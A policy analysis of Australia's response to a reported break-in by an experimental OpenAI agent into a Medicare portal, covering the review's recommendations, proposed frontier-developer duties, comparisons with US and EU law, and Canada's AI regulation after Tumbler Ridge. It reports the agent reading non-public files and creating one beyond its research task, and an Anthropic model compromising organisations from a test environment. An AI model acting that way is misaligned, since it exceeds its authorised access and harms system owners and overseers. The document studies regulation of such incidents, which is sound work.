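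Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, doesn't think the incident's novelty excuses much. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), he calls the company's security "woeful" and says it could have prevented the break-in by disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would also have stopped the agent from doing its task, which was internet research. But OpenAI could have limited the agent to a list of permitted sites or had someone watch it, so Walsh's broader complaint about oversight is fair.

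### What the law required of OpenAI

OpenAI seems to have had no specific legal duty to tell Australia about the breach. In November the rapid review was still recommending that the government consider such a duty, which suggests that none existed. Privacy law protects personal information, and nobody has found that the agent accessed any. The Cyber Security Act (Australian Government, 2024) had set up a board to review cyber incidents, but the board can only review incidents it has been told about or has otherwise learned of.

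Most of the other laws the government was relying on deal with people who use AI or have it used on them. For example, the Australian Government's online guide *AI and Australian law* explains that a product with faulty outputs may breach consumer guarantees. The Medicare agent was not a product, and Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer.

The law firm Mallesons advises that Australian organisations will often be liable for what their AI agents do, under consumer, contract, privacy or negligence law. Only negligence looks promising in this case. Services Australia could argue that OpenAI's carelessness forced it to pay for investigating and repairing the portal. But Albanese has said there is no evidence of harm, and a claim for a few weeks of staff time would matter little to a company of OpenAI's size.

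### Why a criminal charge is difficult

Hacking a government computer is a crime in Australia, so existing law might cover the case. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed by Information Age, could not say whether anyone had committed an offence, but gave the example of a federal one, "unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data". The agent read non-public files and created a new one, which is something like what that offence describes.

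The difficulty is proving the accused's state of mind, which lawyers call the fault element. The prosecutor must usually show both that a forbidden thing happened and that the accused intended it or knew about it. In law, an AI agent is not a person, so it cannot intend or know anything, or be charged. The prosecutor must therefore prove that a human or the company had the intention or knowledge. Hattie thinks this will be "very difficult" when an agent acts in ways its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

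If the police considered the employee who set the task, they would find someone who asked for a figure on skin medicines and may well have expected the agent to find it in a published table. The engineers who connected the agent to the internet knew that it could reach government websites, as any browser can. Their managers may have known that safeguards on experimental models were weaker, but that is not the same as knowing that one of those models would enter a Medicare server.

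Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University, finds it "a bit disingenuous" to call the agent misaligned, because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. If she is right, OpenAI should have expected something of the kind. But failing to expect it would be carelessness, which is not enough for an offence that requires intention or knowledge. Walsh's case for prosecution in Australia has the same problem, since nearly everything he accuses OpenAI of is also carelessness.

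Developers will have a weaker defence if they claim to be surprised by the next breach. The Medicare breach came before the Hugging Face break-in and before Anthropic reported on 30 July that its model had compromised three organisations from a partner's test environment, as the law firm Sparke Helmore notes. A developer that gives a lightly guarded agent internet access today has read about all of these incidents. But knowing that agents sometimes break into systems may not count as knowing about a particular intrusion.

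In September Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences". When a journalist asked him on 10 November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### The eighteen recommendations

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the rapid review. Its *Terms of Reference* covered whether Australia's laws, government arrangements and information sharing were fit for an AI-driven cyber incident, and specifically whether current offences and penalties were sufficient. Services Australia, whose own inbox was involved in the incident, was among the agencies that worked on the review. The government has published the recommendations but not the review itself, and Albanese suggested this was for national security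 reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how critical the reviewers were of the government's own conduct over the nine days.

The government accepted all 18 recommendations and said it had begun to implement them, but several of the important ones commit it only to considering a measure. Recommendation 3, for example, is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents, and it sets no start date.

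A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of recording the incident, Services Australia would have received the email by 15 August and, if someone had opened it, could have closed the hole almost four weeks earlier. To shorten the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents while they run, or check the logs soon afterwards.

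Another recommendation is that agencies consider changing the criminal law, either by adding criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation or by creating a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop the harm. The offence would largely remove the problem Hattie describes, because the case would depend on the company's precautions. A court would ask whether it was reasonable to give an experimental agent internet access with reduced safeguards, and who was supposed to be monitoring it.

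The offence might not cover the incident that inspired it. If the Medicare agent caused no harm, as Albanese believes, OpenAI would be guilty only if the law counted the intrusion itself as harmful conduct. "Reasonable steps" is also vague in a field where testing practice changes every few months, and a jury would have to judge in hindsight what an AI company should have done. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, supports changing the law and said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

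Much of the rest of the review concerns the government's own defences. It proposes AI training for agency staff, stronger basic security and fewer government systems that can be reached from the internet. It also recommends that the AI Safety Institute consider what capacity it needs for research and testing. Agencies in charge of national crisis plans have until the end of 2026 to report how AI could affect the hazards those plans cover. The review also urges the government to encourage frontier developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, so ministers may be trying to attract the same companies they are considering prosecuting.

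The breach alone did not end Australia's reliance on existing law. In July, two months before it learned of the intrusion, the government had created an Office of AI to oversee the design of national AI standards. It had also already forecast standards for 2027 that might include a reporting rule for accidental hacks. The breach gave ministers an Australian case to cite, and on the day they released the recommendations, they also announced six binding duties for frontier developers.

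## What would Australia's proposed duties require of frontier developers?

On 15 July 2026 Albanese said at the University of Sydney that Australia would legislate national standards for AI, with a bill expected in early 2027. He warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies", according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The same day he created the Office of AI in his own department. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), published by the law firm, says the office will coordinate the design of the standards and bring together AI work from across the government. When ministers chose binding rules of some kind, they did not yet know about the Medicare breach and had no incident to justify the rules.

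Those rules were mainly for data centres. The Prime Minister of Australia's media release, *AI in Australia's interests*, deals at length with electricity and water, and promises artists control over their work. It mentions safety only briefly, as one of several requirements that the standards would make easier to check, and in a promise to publish consumer priorities later. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* includes a "digital duty of care" that would make AI companies design their products to prevent harm. This duty might protect a teenager talking to a chatbot, but it would do little for an agency if an unreleased model broke into its server.

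In September the Prime Minister's department (PM&C) used *Getting it right* (2026) to ask for views on AI training and large data centres. By 6 October, twelve days after Albanese revealed the breach, the consultation also covered frontier model safety, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). The breach probably made frontier safety a much bigger part of the planned legislation.

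### A plan that some headlines call a law

On 10 November the government announced that the standards would include six duties for frontier developers. They would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models;
3. notify the government rapidly of incidents;
4. allow independent evaluation of their models;
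5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
6. respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

The government has published little more than this list. It gave no penalty amounts, date for introducing the legislation or estimate of compliance costs, and said it would consult first, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). At the end of November there was still no bill and no legal definition of a covered company.

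Australia's six proposed duties are not yet law, so a developer that ignored them today would face no penalty under them. Some news coverage suggests otherwise. The headline of Mills (2026), *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, suggests that Australia has already legislated, though the article correctly expects legislation in early 2027. A legal trade magazine's report, So (2026), *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, describes the government as establishing a regulator, which does not yet exist.

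The missing definition makes it unclear which companies the duties would cover. The government describes frontier companies as developers of "the most technologically advanced models", which would include OpenAI and Anthropic on any reading. It may not include Moonshot, whose best model is some months behind, or a company that led the field last year and has since dropped back, even though a model doesn't become safer when a rival overtakes it. A fixed compute threshold like California's or the EU's is crude but would avoid this problem.

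The duties would apply to frontier companies that "want to operate in Australia", according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The New Indian Express. A company that opens a Sydney office or sells subscriptions in Australia surely operates there. But an AI agent from a company that does neither can still reach an Australian server, and nobody has said whether that would count as operating there.

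### The rules developers already have

Frontier developers already have similar duties elsewhere. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed.

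These laws are the best guide to what Australia's briefly worded duties might come to require and how much of that would be new for the companies.

### Security controls

AI security includes both preventing theft of a model and containing the model itself. To prevent theft, a developer restricts who can copy the weights, the file of parameters that makes up a trained model, and watches for staff or intruders who try. To contain a model, the developer limits what an experimental agent can reach and has people or software ready to stop the agent. OpenAI has added monitoring of this kind since the breach. Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry that staff can now halt training if a model uses the internet in a way it is not supposed to, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

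The most useful feature of this duty is that it covers development. The Medicare agent ran on an experimental model, so a rule that applied only from release would have missed it. The required strength of the controls also matters, because protecting a model from a criminal gang is expensive and protecting it from a foreign intelligence service costs much more. The EU code requires developers to state which attackers their defences are meant to stop, including outside criminals and their own insiders. California asks large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but lets them choose the level of security.

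### Serious risks

To manage serious risks, a developer would probably list the severe harms its model might contribute to, test for the relevant abilities, and decide in advance which results call for stronger safeguards. For example, it might decide not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen until its safeguards withstand repeated attempts to bypass them. The leading companies already do this, with varying strictness.

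"Serious" could be defined in many ways. California regulates "catastrophic" risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than US$1 billion in damage. The EU code lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. If Australia copied the California definition, its regulator would have no power over most of the harm an AI agent could do to a government website.

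"Manage" is just as vague, because the government has not said what happens when a company and the regulator disagree about whether a risk is acceptable. None of Australia's six proposed duties clearly includes a "power to stop", which *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists among the gaps in the United Kingdom's arrangements.

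### Incident notification

Of the proposed duties, incident reporting comes most directly from the Medicare breach and is the hardest to define. The Associated Press reports that notifiable incidents would include "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that Burke wants companies to report such behaviour "immediately".

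California's SB 53 would have been a poor model here because the breach would probably not have counted as a "critical safety incident". Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent hurt nobody, and nothing published suggests that it deceived OpenAI in that way. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If the breach had counted and the 15 days had run from 12 August, when OpenAI's security team recorded it, the company would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it did.

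Australia therefore needs a broader definition than California's if the duty is to cover the case that prompted it. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that collects reports of such incidents.

A very broad definition could produce too many trivial reports. OpenAI has spoken of billions of agent runs. If only one run in a million went against its intentions, a billion runs would produce a thousand reports, most of them about minor things such as a coding agent deleting the wrong test file. Officials in Canberra would have to find the Medicare breach among them. The law could limit the duty to agents that reach systems belonging to somebody else, or that get past a control meant to stop them. Either limit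 would have covered the Medicare breach and excluded the deleted test file.

The law must also fix when the deadline starts. If it starts at discovery, a company that seldom checks its logs has longer to report. The law must also name who receives the reports, an important detail given that nobody opened the email for almost 36 hours. According to White, they would go to the new regulator, while other accounts mention only the government.

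The rapid review's fourth recommendation is that the government explore protections for developers and others who report AI incidents or near misses, which could encourage candour. The model is Australia's "limited use" rules for cyber incidents, under which regulators generally cannot base action against a company on information it volunteers to the cyber authorities. Similar protection would make sense for near misses. It is harder to justify for reports the law already requires, because a company could then avoid a penalty for carelessness by reporting on time.

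### Independent evaluation

Information Age reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. The burden on developers depends almost entirely on how much access the testers get. Giving them the same access as a paying customer takes almost no effort. Giving them a version with its safeguards switched off reveals much more about what the model can do, but requires the developer to trust the institute's security. To study a case like Medicare, the testers would also need records of what an agent did during training, which companies treat as highly confidential.

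The timing of evaluations is also undecided. An evaluation before release can change the company's decision, whereas from one six months later the public mostly learns about a model it has already been using. A model that a company runs only internally might never be evaluated unless the law covers development as well as release.

SB 53 doesn't require outside testing. A large developer must publish how far it used outside evaluators, but it can report that it used none. Illinois goes further with a law that the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes as the first in any American state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor may only check whether a company followed its own procedures, though, without testing the model. The EU code comes closest to the Australian duty because it expects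 independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for a model much like one already shown to be safe and for a company that searched but could not find anyone qualified.

### Published frameworks and changing standards

The fifth duty should be the easiest for the largest companies, because they could send the Australian government a document they already publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish safety frameworks, as SB 53 requires. According to the explainer *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, the published material must describe how the company has tested its models for dangerous capabilities.

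A published framework is worth having only if the company must also follow it. California requires developers to follow theirs and, if they materially change them, to publish the new version with reasons within 30 days. Australia's announcement would require developers to "maintain and publish" a framework. A company could meet that duty with a framework that promises very little, or with a good one that it quietly weakens before a difficult release.

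The sixth duty, to respond to updated standards and rules, is effectively notice to developers that the other five will change. It matters who may change them. If the Act lets the regulator or a minister write detailed standards, Australia can respond to a new kind of incident within months. Parliament can usually disallow such rules after they are made, but it doesn't debate them first. California has been more cautious. A state department recommends changes to the law's definitions each year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

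The table sets Australia's plan beside the existing rules. The New York figures come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | Australia (announced) | American states | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of "the most technologically advanced models" that want to operate in Australia | California: more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties if revenue also exceeds US$500 million. New York: revenue above US$500 million | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
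| Security | At every stage; no standard given | California: large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights | Binding duty; under the code, developers state which attackers they defend against |
| Risks | "Serious" | California: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over US$1 billion in damage | Weapons, cyber attack, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Incident deadline | "Rapid" | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
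| Independent evaluation | By the AI Safety Institute; no timing given | Illinois: yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
| Framework | Publish and maintain | California and New York: publish | Under the code, give it to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where needed |
| Largest penalty | "Significant" | California: US$1 million per violation. New York: US$1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

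The penalties differ most. A California fine of US$1 million is 0.2% of the revenue a company must have before the heavier duties apply to it. For a developer with revenue of US$10 billion, the EU's maximum would be US$300 million. Walsh, who wants AI companies' leaders to be criminally liable, argues that such firms are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". That is a fair description of the American fines, but less so of the European ones. For "significant" penalties to matter to OpenAI, Australia will need to set them as a percentage of revenue.

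### The regulator and Parliament

The government plans a "targeted" regulator that would supervise the duties and impose the penalties, while the AI Safety Institute would supply the technical knowledge. Companies may speak more freely to the institute's testers if those testers cannot fine them. However, the institute belongs to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, whose ministers are also trying to attract AI investment. It would need some protection from them if its findings were unwelcome. The government has not announced the regulator's budget or its powers to demand documents.

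Besides the power to stop, the British committee's list of gaps includes three other things such a regulator might need: safety evidence before release, compensation for people who are harmed, and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 already protects certain employees who report dangers. Such protection could have mattered in the Medicare case, since people at OpenAI knew about the breach 29 days before Australia did, and any of them might have told the Australian government sooner if the law had protected them. Australia's review came close to this when it proposed protections for "AI developers and others", but the six duties don't mention employees.

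In August, Parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with members from both main parties. On 12 October the committee sent Albanese early recommendations, some of them tougher than anything the government later announced. It wanted independent experts stationed inside the leading companies to report safety findings and incidents. An outside tester would have had to ask the right question to learn of the Medicare breach in August, but an embedded expert might have heard about it anyway. The committee also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting a company train them in Australia.

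AAP reported in The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) that the government had been accused of vetting the letter, and one senator was worried about interference.

The final report followed in late November, with more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee supported an AI safety regulator, which Albanese had already announced, and called for a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI's development. In October it had wanted an ongoing inquiry that could rapidly review new regulation. Before this committee was formed, the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*, from a 2025 inquiry, had proposed a permanent joint committee on AI and emerging technologies.

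A standing committee would be most useful for the sixth duty, because it could question the regulator each time the standards changed. It could do much less about the companies, because it would have no practical way to make an executive in San Francisco attend its hearings. The recommendations are not law, and the government still has to respond to them.

### Duplication and cost

A frontier developer might reasonably complain that several governments are asking it for the same things. After a serious incident, it could have 72 hours to notify New York, perhaps five days to notify the EU and 15 days to notify California, and each defines an incident differently. Australia's proposed duties would add a requirement to report incidents "rapidly".

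This is a good argument against writing a uniquely Australian safety framework, as Australia could accept the California or EU one. SB 53 offers a precedent, since it lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident rule in place of its own. The Productivity Commission found no international consensus for Australia to follow in 2025, but Australia can now borrow from several laws. The argument is weak for notification, because Services Australia would not learn of a vulnerability in its server from a report to Sacramento, and California's definition might not require a report at all.

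Nobody can yet say how much investment the duties would deter, because the government has published no costings and companies don't know what they would have to do. The government argues that clear safety rules attract investment by building trust, which is plausible but also untested. OpenAI has said it will work with ministers on the drafting, and Kwon told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting, which is some evidence that OpenAI finds the burden tolerable. A smaller developer without a compliance department in California and Brussels might find it harder to manage.

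Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thinks the duties would improve security, but that the regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the frontier supply chain by attracting the computers that train models. According to So, she named copyright licensing as the first and main barrier to attracting them, and did not name the safety duties as a barrier.

### Finding people to do the testing

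The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set capability requirements for anyone who tests high-risk models or investigates serious incidents. After the announcement, its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked where those people were in the plan.

Specialists are scarce enough that the EU code makes an exception for the shortage. Illinois's auditors will soon recruit from the same small group, whose members can earn more at the companies they would be checking. The AI Safety Institute had begun testing frontier systems by July and works with similar bodies abroad, so the government can argue that it need not repeat every test. That work helps with evaluation, but less after an incident on an Australian server, when investigators have to work out what a particular agent did. If they cannot, they will depend on the developer's account, as Services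 Australia largely did in September.

### Models that anyone can download

The six duties suit a company that keeps its model on its own computers. They suit open-weight models less well, because anyone can download the weights. After release, the developer cannot see how people use the model, so it can hardly notify Australia of an incident on someone else's computer. It also cannot recall copies people have downloaded, and a user with modest skill can remove many of the safeguards. The British committee calls this kind of release "irreversible" and lists stronger safeguards for it among the gaps it wants filled.

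Some of the duties would still work. The developer could manage serious risks and secure the model until release, which is when doing so matters most. Independent evaluation would be easier, since the AI Safety Institute could download the model and test it without asking anyone. Australia could also put duties on local firms that host or retrain open models. The government would then have to decide when a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes its developer. It asked that question in 2024 but never answered it.

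The remaining gap is that the duties may not cover some foreign developers. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers may have no office or customers in Australia and no plans to seek either. If the duties bind only companies that want to operate in Australia, such a developer could ignore all six, even if a Brisbane hospital ran its model on the hospital's own computers.

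## How has Canada dealt with frontier AI since its AI bill died?

In June 2022, more than two years before Australia proposed its mandatory guardrails, the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The bill reached a parliamentary committee and died there in January 2025. In February 2026, a teenager who had used ChatGPT killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Ministers wanted OpenAI to change its conduct, but they had to ask it to do so voluntarily because they had no AI law to enforce.

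### A bill that left out its main terms

AIDA was part of a larger bill, C-27. The rest of the bill would have rewritten privacy law for businesses and created a tribunal for privacy cases, according to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, AIDA had a few duties for all AI systems and many more for "high-impact" ones. It would have applied to designing and developing AI systems as well as offering them, so it would have covered the companies that train models.

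The original bill did not define a high-impact system, which the government planned to do later by regulation. AI Safety Gov Tracker's *Bill C-27* lists the factors the government had in mind, including danger to health and safety, effects on human rights, the scale of use and whether people could opt out. A company selling hiring software across Canada could guess that its product would count, but it could not confirm this from the bill.

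The bill also left the size of its monetary penalties to regulations, according to the law firm Blakes. But it created offences, such as breaching the duties for high-impact systems or lying to the minister. Another firm, BLG (2022), says a company could have faced criminal penalties for recklessly deploying a system that posed a risk of serious harm, or for developing one with unlawfully obtained data. If a high-impact system created a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could have ordered the company to stop offering it. Australia's six duties have no clear equivalent.

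ChatGPT appeared five months after the bill was introduced, and the bill had no category for a model that people can put to almost any use. In November 2023 the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent the committee amendments that added duties for general-purpose systems and clarified who was responsible for what along the supply chain. They also supplied a list of uses that counted as "high-impact", a term the bill had left undefined. Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) reproduces the definition of a general-purpose system, which covered any AI system designed to be used or adapted for many fields and purposes, including ones its developer had not thought of. The definition had no threshold for compute or revenue, so it did not separate a frontier model from a small free one. Australian officials later borrowed from it and had the same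 problem.

According to a commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, treating general-purpose AI as automatically high-risk was "radically out of step" with other countries. That objection is weaker now because the EU, California, New York and Illinois have all since put duties on developers of general-purpose models. But unlike the Canadian definition, their laws limit the heavier duties to the largest models or the richest companies.

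### Why it never passed

In January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the Governor General prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and killed every bill that had not passed. These included C-27, which the committee was still examining clause by clause, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Parliament prorogued*.

The political calendar ended the bill only because it was still in committee after two and a half years. Much of that delay came from the bill's thin drafting. The minister took seventeen months to produce amendments covering general-purpose models, and nine months later a law firm's guide to AIDA by Guilmain, Wagner and Antaki (2024) still described them as proposals. The minister had warned the committee that delay could leave AI systems "unregulated in Canada for many more years", according to Fasken (2023), another law firm.

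Poor consultation probably added to the bill's problems. The lawyer Sookman (2023) describes "significant and sustained criticism" of AIDA, and says the committee had to insist before the minister handed over amendments he had said were available. The next government seems to have learned from this, because it began its own AI policy with a public consultation.

Critics also blame the decision to bundle AIDA with privacy reform, which tied a well-understood subject to a new and disputed one. Bundling may have slowed the bill, but it can't fully explain the failure, because an earlier privacy bill with no AI act attached, C-11, also died when the government called an election in 2021.

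The case that industry opposition stopped AIDA is weaker. The Mondaq commentary shows that business lawyers disliked parts of the bill, but not that their opposition stopped it, and the committee was still working on it when Parliament closed. A better-drafted bill might well have passed in 2024.

### A strategy instead of a statute

Canada was left with a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI, which the government had published in 2023 as a stopgap until AIDA took effect. AI Governance Tracker's *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada* lists the code among the department's instruments. Companies that signed made commitments on matters such as safety, transparency and human oversight, but no regulator could enforce them.

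After the April 2025 election, the new prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI. According to Baker McKenzie, Solomon launched a 30-day consultation that September, which drew more than 11,000 submissions.

The result was a national strategy, *AI for All*, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched on 4 June 2026. It is mainly a plan to get Canadians using AI. The government wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from about 12% to 60% by 2034, and hopes for C$200 billion in extra economic growth. CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy* (2026) calls the document "light on timelines and details".

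*Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* presents safety largely as a way to win trust, since people avoid technology they fear. Its chapter on protecting Canadians promises new privacy and online safety laws, a certification scheme for trustworthy products and C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which tests models. The government set aside the same amount to help artists and other creators use AI. On frontier models, it promises only to "proactively work with" the companies and with other countries against cyber and national security threats. The chapter proposes no law on how developers train or test models.

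The government also has a commercial interest in how frontier AI is regulated. Its strategy describes Canada as home to one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world, presumably meaning Cohere. The government plans to support such national champions with contracts and help in raising capital. Cohere's models fall below the compute threshold that Schwab and colleagues use, and duties that applied only above a high threshold would spare the company for now. The government's interest therefore doesn't rule out a frontier law, but it gives ministers a reason to move carefully.

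Two bills followed within two weeks. Bill C-36, on privacy, has rules on automated decisions, such as a program refusing someone a loan, but no separate AI act, as the law firm Gowling WLG notes. Its maximum fine would be C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In July it was still awaiting second-reading debate, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). The other bill, C-34, covers social media and chatbots and was strongly influenced by what happened in Tumbler Ridge.

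### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Employees reviewed the account, banned it and considered telling the police. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, by the law professor Geist (2026), reports that they decided not to because the account did not meet the company's standard of an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The user opened a second account, which OpenAI did not detect.

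The user carried out the attack in February 2026, about seven months after the ban. OpenAI then contacted the police, who confirmed this to reporters (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* made the ban public on 20 February. By the following Monday, Solomon had called OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa, according to The Canadian Press (*OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says*, 2026).

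Four ministers met the company on 24 February. Solomon came out disappointed. Two days later O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent him a letter with a list of promises. OpenAI would:

- keep improving its criteria for reporting users to the police, together with the Canadian government and outside experts, and be open about its reporting;
- set up direct points of contact with Canadian police;
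- direct users in distress to help in their own area, where it knows their location;
- get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds its systems use to detect possible violence.

The police contacts are the clearest result of ministerial pressure, because O'Leary writes that the ministers asked for them. The most important change seems to be one OpenAI made some months before the letter, when it worked with mental health and law enforcement experts on its criteria for reporting accounts and stopped expecting a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary writes that under the newer criteria the company would have reported the account it banned in June.

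That admission is awkward because if OpenAI had relaxed its criteria before February, it could have rechecked the accounts it had banned under the stricter ones and might have found this one in time. O'Leary doesn't promise in the letter to do such a search in the future either.

Nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell whether it has kept its promises. The letter has no deadlines and provides for no outside check, and its promise to "continue to strengthen" is vague enough to be hard to break. A police force would know whether it had been given a contact, but only OpenAI knows how many returning users its systems miss.

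OpenAI later came into conflict with British Columbia, although O'Leary had written of "an ongoing partnership with federal and provincial governments". In September the province's premier, David Eby, accused the company of walking away from mediation, which he blamed for 30 new lawsuits by witnesses to the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province had hired lawyers in Canada and the United States by July, as Hitchins (2026) reported in *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel*, and it filed its own suit in California later in September. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. The letter had promised cooperation with the police investigation,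 so refusing the province may not have broken that promise.

### If OpenAI had refused

Solomon could invite OpenAI to a meeting and tell the press, but he could not compel it to attend. If the company had stayed away, or had come and conceded nothing, ministers could have criticised it in public, stopped buying its products or introduced a bill. The police could have gone to court for evidence about the shooting. None of this would have forced OpenAI to change how it decides when to report a user. When the Government of Canada (2026) introduced C-34, it acknowledged that "very little" in existing law requires online services to prevent harm.

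AIDA would probably not have helped much. It would have let the minister stop a dangerous system, but shutting off ChatGPT for every Canadian would be an extreme response to a dispute about when to call the police. Its duties for general-purpose systems might have made OpenAI assess the risk of violent users, but OpenAI could have done that and still set the same threshold for calling the police.

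### What Bill C-34 would change

The government introduced C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Its best-known provision would ban children under 16 from having social media accounts. It would also regulate chatbots. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the service would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this "almost certainly a direct response to the Tumbler Ridge shooting".

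The bill would not require the company to tell the police. An operator would have to publish a digital safety plan, which the law firm McCarthy Tétrault says must describe any protocol for escalating cases to the police and how often the operator uses it. A company without a protocol would apparently have nothing to describe. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times opinion piece hostile to the bill, reads the clause as asking for the criteria only "if any exist". A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. If OpenAI repeated its June 2025 decision under C-34, it would probably still be acting lawfully.

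There is a fair argument against a duty to report. Geist prefers transparency to mandatory police reports, and the Epoch Times piece warns that people will avoid asking about crime, extremism or mental illness if they think the police may read the chat. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users. If a reporting rule wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of 300 million people, police would receive 3,000 reports about people who had planned nothing. Publishing the criteria for reporting would at least let Canadians debate the threshold, which they could not do before the shooting.

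C-34 would do much less about dangers specific to frontier models. Its list of harmful content includes child abuse material, incitement to violence and terrorism, but not instructions for making a pathogen, unless a regulator could fit them under terrorism. It also regulates services rather than models. The blogger arcanistzed points out in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem* that the bill defines a chatbot service as something the public reaches through a website or application and that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The bill would not cover a Canadian version of the Medicare portal break-in, because the agent responsible was an experimental model in an internal run.

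The blogger also criticizes how the bill would treat small firms. A Toronto company that builds a tutoring chatbot on a rented frontier model can change the chatbot's filters and instructions, but it cannot retrain the model to stop claiming to be human. The bill would still hold the company responsible for "adequate" measures, without giving criteria for what is adequate.

The penalties are large enough to matter to OpenAI. The Commission could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and a court could fine an operator up to 5% for the most serious offences. The Commission could also issue orders with the force of a Federal Court order. In September, Solomon promised a regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*).

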